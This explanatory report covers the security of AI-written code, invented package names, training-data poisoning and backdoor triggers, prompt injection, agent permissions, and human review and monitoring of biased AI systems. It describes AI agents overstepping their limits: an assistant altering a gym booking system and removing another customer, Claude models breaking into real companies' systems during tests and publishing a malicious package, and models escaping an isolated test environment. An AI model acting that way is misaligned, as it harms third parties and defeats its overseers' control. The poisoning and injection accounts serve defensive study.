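*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that AI agents had written on security matters. A scanner called Semgrep flagged a new issue in 15.4% of them.

### Why 12% and 62% can both be right

The studies count different things in different kinds of code.

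| Source of the figure | Code examined | What counted as a flaw | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | Public files credited to AI | A pattern that CodeQL recognises | 12% of files |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Short functions by the newest flagships | Works, but fails an attack test | 13–28% of attempts |
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot's answers to risky scenarios | A vulnerability of a known type | About 40% of programs |
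| Blain and Noiseux | Security-sensitive programs by older models | A risky pattern or a solver's proof | 56% of programs |
| The analysis of 331,000 programs | C programs from nine models | A fault found by formal analysis | At least 62% of programs |

The same model can write insecure code at very different rates depending on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working but insecure code in 13% of attempts at short functions. The figure was 64% in Wu and colleagues' test, where 89% of its solutions worked but only 25% were also secure.

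The detection method matters about as much. Santos de Moura and colleagues describe an earlier study of Copilot in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 74%. The 12% for public files therefore probably understates how common flaws are. The rates above 50% are probably too high for everyday code, much of which never handles passwords, memory or untrusted input.

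The table gives no rates for human-written code, but two experiments compared programmers with and without an AI assistant. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code yet felt more confident about it. Schreiber and Tippe cite the other experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, as finding the opposite, but Blain and Noiseux cite it as evidence that people who accept suggestions without review introduce more flaws. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old.

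### Packages that don't exist

Most programs rely on *packages*, code that other people have published in a public registry. A programmer installs one by typing its name. Models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, and anyone with an email address can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it. A programmer who later follows the same advice installs the malicious code. Attackers did something similar long before AI by registering names that people were likely to type by mistake.

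In the latest measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. In 2024, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test did about as well as the others, so most of the progress has come from open models catching up. All five models had a higher rate for Python than for JavaScript. The questions were the same as in 2024 and may since have entered the models' training data, which would make the new rates misleadingly low.

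All five models invented the same 104 package names, and an attacker who registers one of these can reach users of several companies' models at once. Churilov found that within about six months, people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%), and at least one of the 25 had carried malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers out. The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

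Checking whether a package exists before installing it blocks names that nobody has registered, but it does not block names that an attacker has registered. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small models running on a user's own computer already existed in the Python registry, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. It would be safer to also check who published the package and when, or to allow only packages from an approved list.

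### Using AI to find and repair flaws

Models can often recognise flaws that they wrote themselves. Blain and Noiseux asked five models to review the security of 89 programs that the models had written, all with proven flaws. The models recognised 70 as vulnerable, so they usually had the relevant knowledge and hadn't applied it while writing. But a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms the models would raise on safe code.

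Surikov also tested whether AI models could fix flaws in their own code. Four Claude models each wrote Python code for 26 tasks in repeated runs. A separate AI reviewer and two scanners, CodeQL and Bandit, examined the code, and the model that wrote it then tried to fix it. The average number of scanner findings per program fell from 1.34 to about 0.6, a reduction of 57%. When the model received only the AI reviewer's comments, the reduction was 42%. The 42% figure is fairer because in the full version the model saw findings from the same scanners that were later used to measure its repairs.

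Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding, so a developer has to scan the code again after each repair. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6's code had the fewest findings after repair.

Using a second model may help because different models miss different flaws. In Wu and colleagues' test, the best of the six agents produced a secure version for 113 of the 450 tasks, but 198 tasks had a secure version from at least one agent. A developer would still need a way to tell which version was secure, and no agent produced a secure version for the other 252 tasks.

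The evidence on fixes in real projects is contradictory. In one analysis, Wang and colleagues found that AI accounted for a larger share of new vulnerabilities than of fixes in every programming language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. In their timeline, however, AI usually accounted for a larger share of fixes than of new vulnerabilities, and the gap widened in 2025 as more capable agents arrived. The timeline fits the laboratory results better, but both analyses rely on the same unreliable detector.

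### What scans catch before release

Many companies scan code automatically before releasing it. Most scanners read the code without running it, which makes them fast and cheap. Some of their rules look for functions known to be dangerous, while others trace a visitor's text through the program to see whether it reaches a sensitive operation. CodeQL can find the SQL injection shown earlier this way. Scanners also find passwords written directly into the code. These flaws are among the most severe that Schreiber and Tippe found in public files.

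Scanners do much worse when the flaw lies in arithmetic. Blain and Noiseux tried six common tools on programs from their collection, including 90 with proven flaws, mostly memory-size errors like the one described above. The tools flagged only two of the 90, both because of an unrelated dangerous function in the same program. CodeQL flagged none. A vendor chose these flaws to suit its own product, so the 98% miss rate applies to this kind of error and not to flaws in general. Still, a clean scan of C code doesn't show that its memory arithmetic is safe.

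The alternative is to run the program and attack it. This produces fewer false alarms, because a program fails the test only if the attack works. Wu and colleagues had to rewrite many existing security tests because they inspected the code's text, and some would have passed a vulnerable program if it contained the right comment. But an attack test covers only the attacks somebody thought to write. Researchers who rebuild a project with a known vulnerability already know which attack to try, but a developer testing new software has to guess.

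Changing models is a good reason to repeat all of these checks. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, was less secure than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 weakest categories that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined. A company that upgraded but relied on its old results would have missed the decline.

A scan cannot detect a violation of a rule that nobody has written down. If a customer-service page shows one customer's address to another, the code may contain no dangerous function or arithmetic error and may do exactly what the request described. In Wu and colleagues' test, reminding the models to be secure barely helped with this type of flaw. The software's owner has to state who may see what before anyone can write a test for it.

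## What new weaknesses does an AI model bring to the system around it?

An AI model adds three weaknesses that ordinary software mostly lacks. Its behaviour comes from its training data, so someone who plants material in that data may be able to change how it behaves (data poisoning). It doesn't reliably separate its instructions from the text it reads, so an outsider may be able to redirect it with an email or a web page (prompt injection). And if it has permission to send messages, spend money or run programs, an error can do far more damage than a wrong answer would. Developers can make data poisoning and prompt injection harder but can't yet rule them out, so much of the practical advice is about limiting what a misdirected model can do.

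### A few hundred planted documents

Language models learn largely from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would protect large models, because even 0.1% of their training data is a lot of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI developer Anthropic, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each model's training data, which taught the model to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

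At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of them. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models train on more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which probably explains why the extra text didn't weaken the attack.

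In fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The planted behaviour was more worrying here, because the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it otherwise refused.

The study does not show that 250 documents could make a commercial model leak passwords or write unsafe code. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complex one might need more examples. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the planted behaviour survives commercial models' safety training, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour. The result means that a large dataset can't be relied on to dilute an attacker's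 documents, but it is not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model in use.

If someone had planted a backdoor in the model, routine testing would probably miss it. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to type it.

### Poisoning aimed at one group

An attacker can also use poisoning to create bias. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained models to detect pneumonia using a collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. They targeted one sex or age group at a time and changed some of its training labels from "pneumonia" to "no finding". The resulting models missed more pneumonia in the targeted group, but they report that overall performance did not suffer. When they targeted women or men, the bias also appeared on X-rays from two other collections.

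Averaging hides this damage best when the affected group is small. If poisoning raises the share of missed cases from 20% to 60% in a group with 5% of the cases, the overall figure rises only to 22%. The same rise in a group with half of the cases would double the overall figure to 40%, which somebody would probably notice.

Such attacks can be detected by comparing the groups, although Kulkarni and colleagues call them undetectable. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) design an attack that widens the gap between groups while largely preserving accuracy. They note that it may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the targeted group's results.

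*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a test on census records in which poisoning the training data cut a model's accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. Removing demographic information from the inputs doesn't prevent the attack. In another test, the model received only photographs of faces, but the attack still lowered accuracy for one ethnic and age group from 100% to 60% because the model had learned to recognise the group from the pixels.

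The evidence on chatbots is weaker. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small language models on ordinary examples plus between 4 and 200 that paired African American English with toxic replies. Their figures are too erratic to support their conclusion that even minimal poisoning makes a model more toxic towards people who write in that dialect. With 200 planted examples among 15,000 ordinary ones, the toxicity score of the smaller of their two main models rose from 0.6 to 66.1, but that of the larger one fell from 5.3 to 2.4. Four of the six poisoned versions of the larger model scored lower than the unpoisoned version. Both models did become much more toxic when planted examples made up 5% of the data.

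Someone may therefore have caused a gap between groups deliberately, by planting records in the training data. Comparing outcomes by group reveals the gap either way, but if it was deliberate, the developer has to find and remove the planted records before retraining, or the new model will learn from them too.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

The safe database query in the previous section works because the database receives the programmer's command and the visitor's text separately. A language model instead receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one sequence of tokens, and predicts what comes next.

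In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. An applicant can attempt a prompt injection by hiding text in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may do so. The applicant doesn't need access to the employer's computers. David C warns that many experienced security professionals assume prompt injection resembles SQL injection, a database flaw, and so expect a similar fix.

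A filter can block known malicious instructions in the text a model reads, but attackers can reword them in endless ways. Developers can also label outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to the developer's instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still follow an attacker's instructions.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model followed planted instructions at least some of the time. The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rates may be out of date.

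Even a 0.5% attack success rate is high for a security measure, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 200 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success, whereas a safe database query would block all 200. At a success rate of 8.5%, 26 attempts would be enough for a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, and an alert operator may notice the failures.

Neither the agencies nor the developers expect to eliminate prompt injection. David C wrote in December 2025 that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as the database flaw. That month, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from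 five countries co-wrote, claims only that controls on a model's input can "partially mitigate" many common risks.

OpenAI is more hopeful about making attacks rare and hard to carry out. It trained one model to find attacks on its web-browsing assistant, then trained the assistant to resist them. In one attack found this way, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the assistant followed a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI's attacking model has a good chance of finding weaknesses before outsiders do because it can see the assistant's private reasoning and they can't. OpenAI gives no figures for how much the extra training helped.

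According to David C, security researchers described the database flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and the flaw is now rare in websites. It became rare because programmers, after a decade of break-ins, adopted a fix that removes the cause, and language models have no equivalent fix.

### What the model is allowed to do

Whether a planted instruction is harmless or ruinous depends on what the program lets its model do. The email program described at the start could leak the inbox only because its model could send messages as well as summarise them. David C therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use.

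Security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented company that uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through other software, to handle its purchasing. To save effort, the company gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. These actions look normal in the logs because a trusted agent carried them out.

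An AI system with excessive permissions can cause harm even without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had wanted the classes but had not approved this way of getting them.

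### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed much more serious cases, in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Each test gave a model a fictional scenario and asked it to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company, were connected to it.

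In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database containing several hundred rows of that company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

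The tests lacked an ordinary control: nobody had properly checked that the test machines were cut off from the internet, and nobody was watching the logs closely enough to catch the problem while the tests ran. In a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident from January, Anthropic wrote that it believes none of this would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

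The models' behaviour also contributed. In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as an operational failure, because the models' written reasoning often described the real systems as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

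A better-behaved model would have done less harm, but the designers also relied on a sentence in a prompt when they needed a network barrier. The sentence was false, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat everything they found as fictional. Anthropic thinks a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet.

Isolation can fail, however. The same Anthropic post describes an earlier disclosure by OpenAI that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A test like that needs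 narrower limits, such as a list of the addresses the model may contact.

### Limits on damage, and what they cost

David C recommends that designers rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. Ordinary software can enforce a fixed rule regardless of what text the model has read. However, each rule also stops the model from doing something useful.

| Limit | What it prevents | What the user gives up |
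|---|---|---|
| The model can read email but not send it | Leaks and false messages by email | Automatic replies |
| The model browses without the user's logins | Actions in the user's accounts | Help with most bookings, banking and shopping |
| A person confirms each payment or message | Actions nobody approved | Time, and the chance to leave the model unattended |
| The model has no internet connection | Contact with outside systems | Current information and new software packages |

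It is unclear how much containment reduces an agent's usefulness in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to put containment ahead of efficiency, but they don't measure the efficiency lost. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which excludes many of the jobs companies would most like to automate.

David C favours a stricter rule, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger can't send email from an employee's account, so a model reading a stranger's message shouldn't be able to either. This rule would have prevented the false resignation, but it would also prevent the model from paying an invoice that arrived by email, since that task requires both reading an outsider's text and spending the company's money.

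A company can recover some of the lost usefulness by dividing the work. One model could read the invoice and fill in a form with the supplier, amount and account number. Ordinary software would then pay only if those details matched an approved supplier and an existing order. An instruction planted in the invoice could still cause the model to fill in the form incorrectly, but it couldn't cause a payment to a stranger. However, someone has to design this process in advance, so it won't help with unexpected requests, where a general-purpose agent is most useful.

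The agencies also recommend checking an agent's authority at every request, giving it temporary credentials and starting it in a narrow role that grows as the organisation learns how it behaves. They want designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval, especially actions that are hard to reverse. Sending an email is one example, because it can't be recalled once someone has read it.

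In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked better permission frameworks for agents third in importance among the field's priorities. Some of the paper's writers disclose a commercial interest in its recommendations. One co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, and three work for Irregular, the company whose test environments were involved in the Anthropic incidents.

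Tight permissions limit what a model can do, but they don't make its answers right. A poisoned X-ray model that can't open a file or send a message can still miss pneumonia in the targeted group. A recruitment model with no tools can still give a high score to the applicant who hid an instruction in a CV. When the model's answer is the decision, an organisation has to check the answers. If it can't tolerate the errors that remain, David C suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

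## Does a human reviewer catch the fault?

Human reviewers sometimes catch the fault, but not reliably. In a large experiment, people who received racially biased hiring recommendations mostly followed them. Recruiters at a Danish job portal did better, contacting a more even mix of men and women than the AI suggested. Programmers often accept insecure code from an AI assistant, although it is unclear how much better they would do alone.

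### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, know enough about the case, have self-control, and intend to do the job properly. In practice, a reviewer needs time, authority to overrule the system, and information that didn't come from it. For example, a recruiter who sees only an applicant's score can't check whether the score is right.

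Organisations often appoint reviewers without giving them these things. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, but their targets put the number of demands ahead of accuracy.

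The fault must also be visible in a single case. An unsafe database query is, because anyone who knows what to look for can see the mistake in the line of code, but bias usually isn't. Suppose a recruiter reviews the system's decisions on 10 men and 10 women a day, all equally qualified, and the system advances 50% of the men and 40% of the women. No single rejection looks odd, since the system rejects half of the men too. On about four days in ten, it will advance at least as many women as men. The gap would typically take about 20 working days to reach statistical significance, and the recruiter would notice it only by keeping a tally by gender. A recruiter who reads only the files that the system advanced will never see its wrongful rejections.

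### Choosing with a biased AI

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a racially biased AI. They recruited 575 people in the US online, 528 of whom gave usable data, and asked them to make hiring decisions for 16 occupations. Eight were well-paid, high-status jobs, such as construction manager, and eight were low-paid, low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. An attentive participant had to choose either both white candidates and one of the two qualified candidates of color, or one white candidate and both of the others.

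Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with three sets of simulated recommendations. The neutral set recommended one white and one non-white candidate. The moderately biased set favoured white candidates as often as three real language models did, or favoured non-white candidates at that same rate. The severely biased set recommended only white candidates or only non-white ones. The table gives the share of cases in which the AI and the participants each favoured the white candidates.

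| Recommendations | AI, high-status jobs | People, high-status jobs | AI, low-status jobs | People, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

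Without AI or with neutral recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it in roughly 85% to 91% of cases. When choosing candidates for high-status jobs, even participants who called the recommendations poor became 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

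The experiment probably overstates how far people would follow an AI against their own judgement. The candidates were equally good, so a participant lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. The experiment is stronger evidence that people don't notice bias one decision at a time, because each participant saw only one moderately biased and one severely biased set. The researchers also had to drop about a third of the 2,300 decisions, some because participants chose the unqualified candidate and others because of an error in the recommendations.

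Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person pairs racial groups with high or low status, and many employers use such tests in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first can raise selection of candidates who don't fit a job's stereotype by 13%. This is weak evidence that such training works, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant and people's test scores did not predict their choices.

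### Professionals who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier either done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

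A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so the generic AI's bias was always visible.

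The warning made no measurable difference to how closely people followed the AI. Professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the grades were far apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time. The generic AI still affected the result, with professionals who used it favouring men and those without AI slightly favouring women. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

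Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their study were reluctant to trust an algorithm, whereas Wilson and colleagues' participants deferred to one. The tasks may explain the difference, since the professionals chose between applicants who really differed, with money at stake. Human review failed to prevent discrimination in both experiments. Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed some of the professionals and found that they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

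### When the reviewer learns the AI's errors

Working with a biased system may also worsen a reviewer's independent judgement. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, through experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

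Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. As in the cooking example, the cause was weak evidence, because people's answers were often wrong. The model didn't enlarge the lean when the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point lean towards "sad", but it called every group sad when they used random labels with the same lean.

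New participants then worked with the model. They gave their own answer first, saw the model's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they gave "more sad" as their first answer 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last round. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its error.

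Other participants did the same task with answers from people instead of a model, and their judgement did not shift significantly. They changed their answer in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those working with the AI. The label accounted for part of this difference. When participants saw human answers labelled as an AI's, they changed their own in 32% of disagreements.

Unlike the experiment with sad faces, a further experiment involved social groups. Participants looked at six people of different races and genders and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They picked a white man 32% of the time. After they saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, they picked a white man 38% of the time. A comparison group saw abstract patterns instead, and its choices did not change significantly. The researchers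 did not test how long the effect lasted.

An accurate AI, by contrast, improved people's own judgments. When people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 while they worked with an accurate program, again on answers they gave before seeing the program's. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own estimates by about 2 points. Relative to where they had started, the two programs influenced people equally, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. A reviewer may therefore be a poor judge of whether a biased system has affected them.

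### Recruiters at work

These experiments used artificial tasks because real hiring data are hard to get, as Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the résumé study, explains in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, had such data because Kaya works for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has given them an optional list of 100 candidates before they search.

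Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each way of working, they calculated women's impact ratio from the shares of women and men in the database whom recruiters contacted. For the AI alone, they assumed that Jobindex would contact the top candidates on the list.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
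| Recruiters who looked at the list, all contacts | 0.85 |
| – contacts taken from the list | 0.79 |
| – contacts from their own searches afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters did reduce the AI's gender gap here. They met more of the conditions for useful review than the participants in the résumé experiment, because they could search the whole database themselves, had no four-minute limit, and made the final choice. The ratio rose at each stage as they looked more closely at the candidates. But they probably weren't correcting a bias they had noticed, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender. They may have judged the CVs differently from the AI, which Kaya and Bogers suspect learned from a time when recruiters could see names and photos.

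The claim that people and AI together are fairer than people alone is less secure. The recruiters decided for themselves which vacancies to use the list for, partly by difficulty and industry, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. The AI's own suggestions suggest that they did, with a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list and roughly 0.68 for the others. That difference is most of the size of the improvement from 0.81 to 0.85. (The paper gives this improvement as 0.063, but 0.854 minus 0.813 is 0.041.)

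The ratios also compare the people contacted with everyone in the database, whether or not they suited the job. Some of the gap could therefore reflect which vacancies Jobindex handled, but not all of it, because women were also underrepresented in about 85% of job categories when Kaya and Bogers limited the comparison to CVs in the same category.

### Programmers and insecure code

A security flaw is often visible in a single piece of code, so review should work better for security flaws than for bias. The best-known early test had discouraging results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. They randomly chose 33 to receive an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. Everyone could search the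 internet.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In the database task, 36% of participants with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it. In one transcript, a participant received working but insecure code for signing messages. The participant fixed an error message and wrote tests, but checked only whether the code worked before handing it in.

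People with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure than people without it did, on every task. In the file task, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant much more than those who wrote secure code. In about 87% of the secure answers, people had substantially changed the assistant's suggestions.

The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the study's fame suggests. The comparison group had only 14 people, so one person changes its results by 7 percentage points. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and security training, the overall effect just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the effects on individual tasks remained significant after correction for repeated testing. Sandoval and colleagues found a small effect in their experiment, which *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports as 10%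 more security bugs with an assistant, in C code only.

A newer study, *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), tested 44 professional developers, each with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without it, so the study can't show whether assistants make code less secure. It does support the finding about misplaced confidence, because many of the developers didn't realise that their finished code was insecure. They knew that the researchers would assess security, but only a few raised it with Copilot. Their professional experience was not enough to make them good reviewers.

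### Changes to the review

One safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge defendants in invented criminal cases and varied when the AI's advice appeared. Wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. However, answering first protects individual decisions better than it keeps reviewers' own judgement from shifting over time. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered first, and their judgement still drifted towards the AI's over a few hundred trials.

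Explaining the AI's reasoning can make a reviewer's decisions worse. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the AI's recommendation was wrong, a simple explanation made their choices less accurate. An explanation may help a reviewer who has time to check it, but it can make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Another approach is to change what the reviewer receives. Kaya and Bogers describe a study by Peng and colleagues in which the AI's shortlists were balanced between men and women. The balance reduced gender bias in the final choices for some occupations, but not for those where the people choosing had strong preferences. The fair AI in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also had a partial effect.

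Improving the AI can also make the reviewer less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when they had a higher-quality one. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel." An employer that measured only its AI's accuracy would miss this loss.

When reviewing code, asking a specific question works better than reading through it generally. Developers in the Copilot study sometimes got more secure code by asking Copilot about a particular security problem, but it didn't reliably find every kind of mistake. Developers also have to know enough to ask, and many who most needed to ask thought their code was already secure.

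The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study also asked for clearer rules on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment tested neither change. Feedback would be especially useful against bias if it included totals by group, which a reviewer can't see in individual files.

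## What does monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

Monitoring is good at catching bias that lasts and affects many people, because it combines cases that a reviewer sees one at a time. It often misses bias against small groups, and it can't count errors until someone records the actual outcomes. For security, it mostly reveals attacks that have already happened. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where hospitals have used prediction models for decades.

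### The parts of a monitor

Suppose an employer monitors a model that screens job applicants. For every application, the employer's software logs the date, the position, the version of the model, the inputs, the score, the recommendation and the recruiter's final decision. If applicants state their race or sex, the employer keeps the answers in a separate file that the model can't read. The employer adds outcomes to the log once they are known, such as whether a new employee stayed for a year.

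Each month, a program sorts the decisions by position and group and calculates selection rates and impact ratios. It also calculates error rates if there are enough outcomes, and compares the month's inputs and scores with those from the model's first months. The employer decides in advance what triggers an alarm, for example an impact ratio below 0.8 that is unlikely to be due to chance.

An alarm is useful only if someone is responsible for responding to it. According to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), some health organisations make three people responsible for each model: a clinician who knows the patients, a data scientist who can interpret the figures and an IT specialist who runs the system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework used at Stanford Health Care that ties monitoring to specific actions when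 a system fails.

Many organisations lack these parts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US standards agency NIST held with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants questioned whether anyone had recorded a baseline to compare against, wanted thresholds for triggering a review, and said it was often unclear what to do about an anomaly.

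### Kinds of drift

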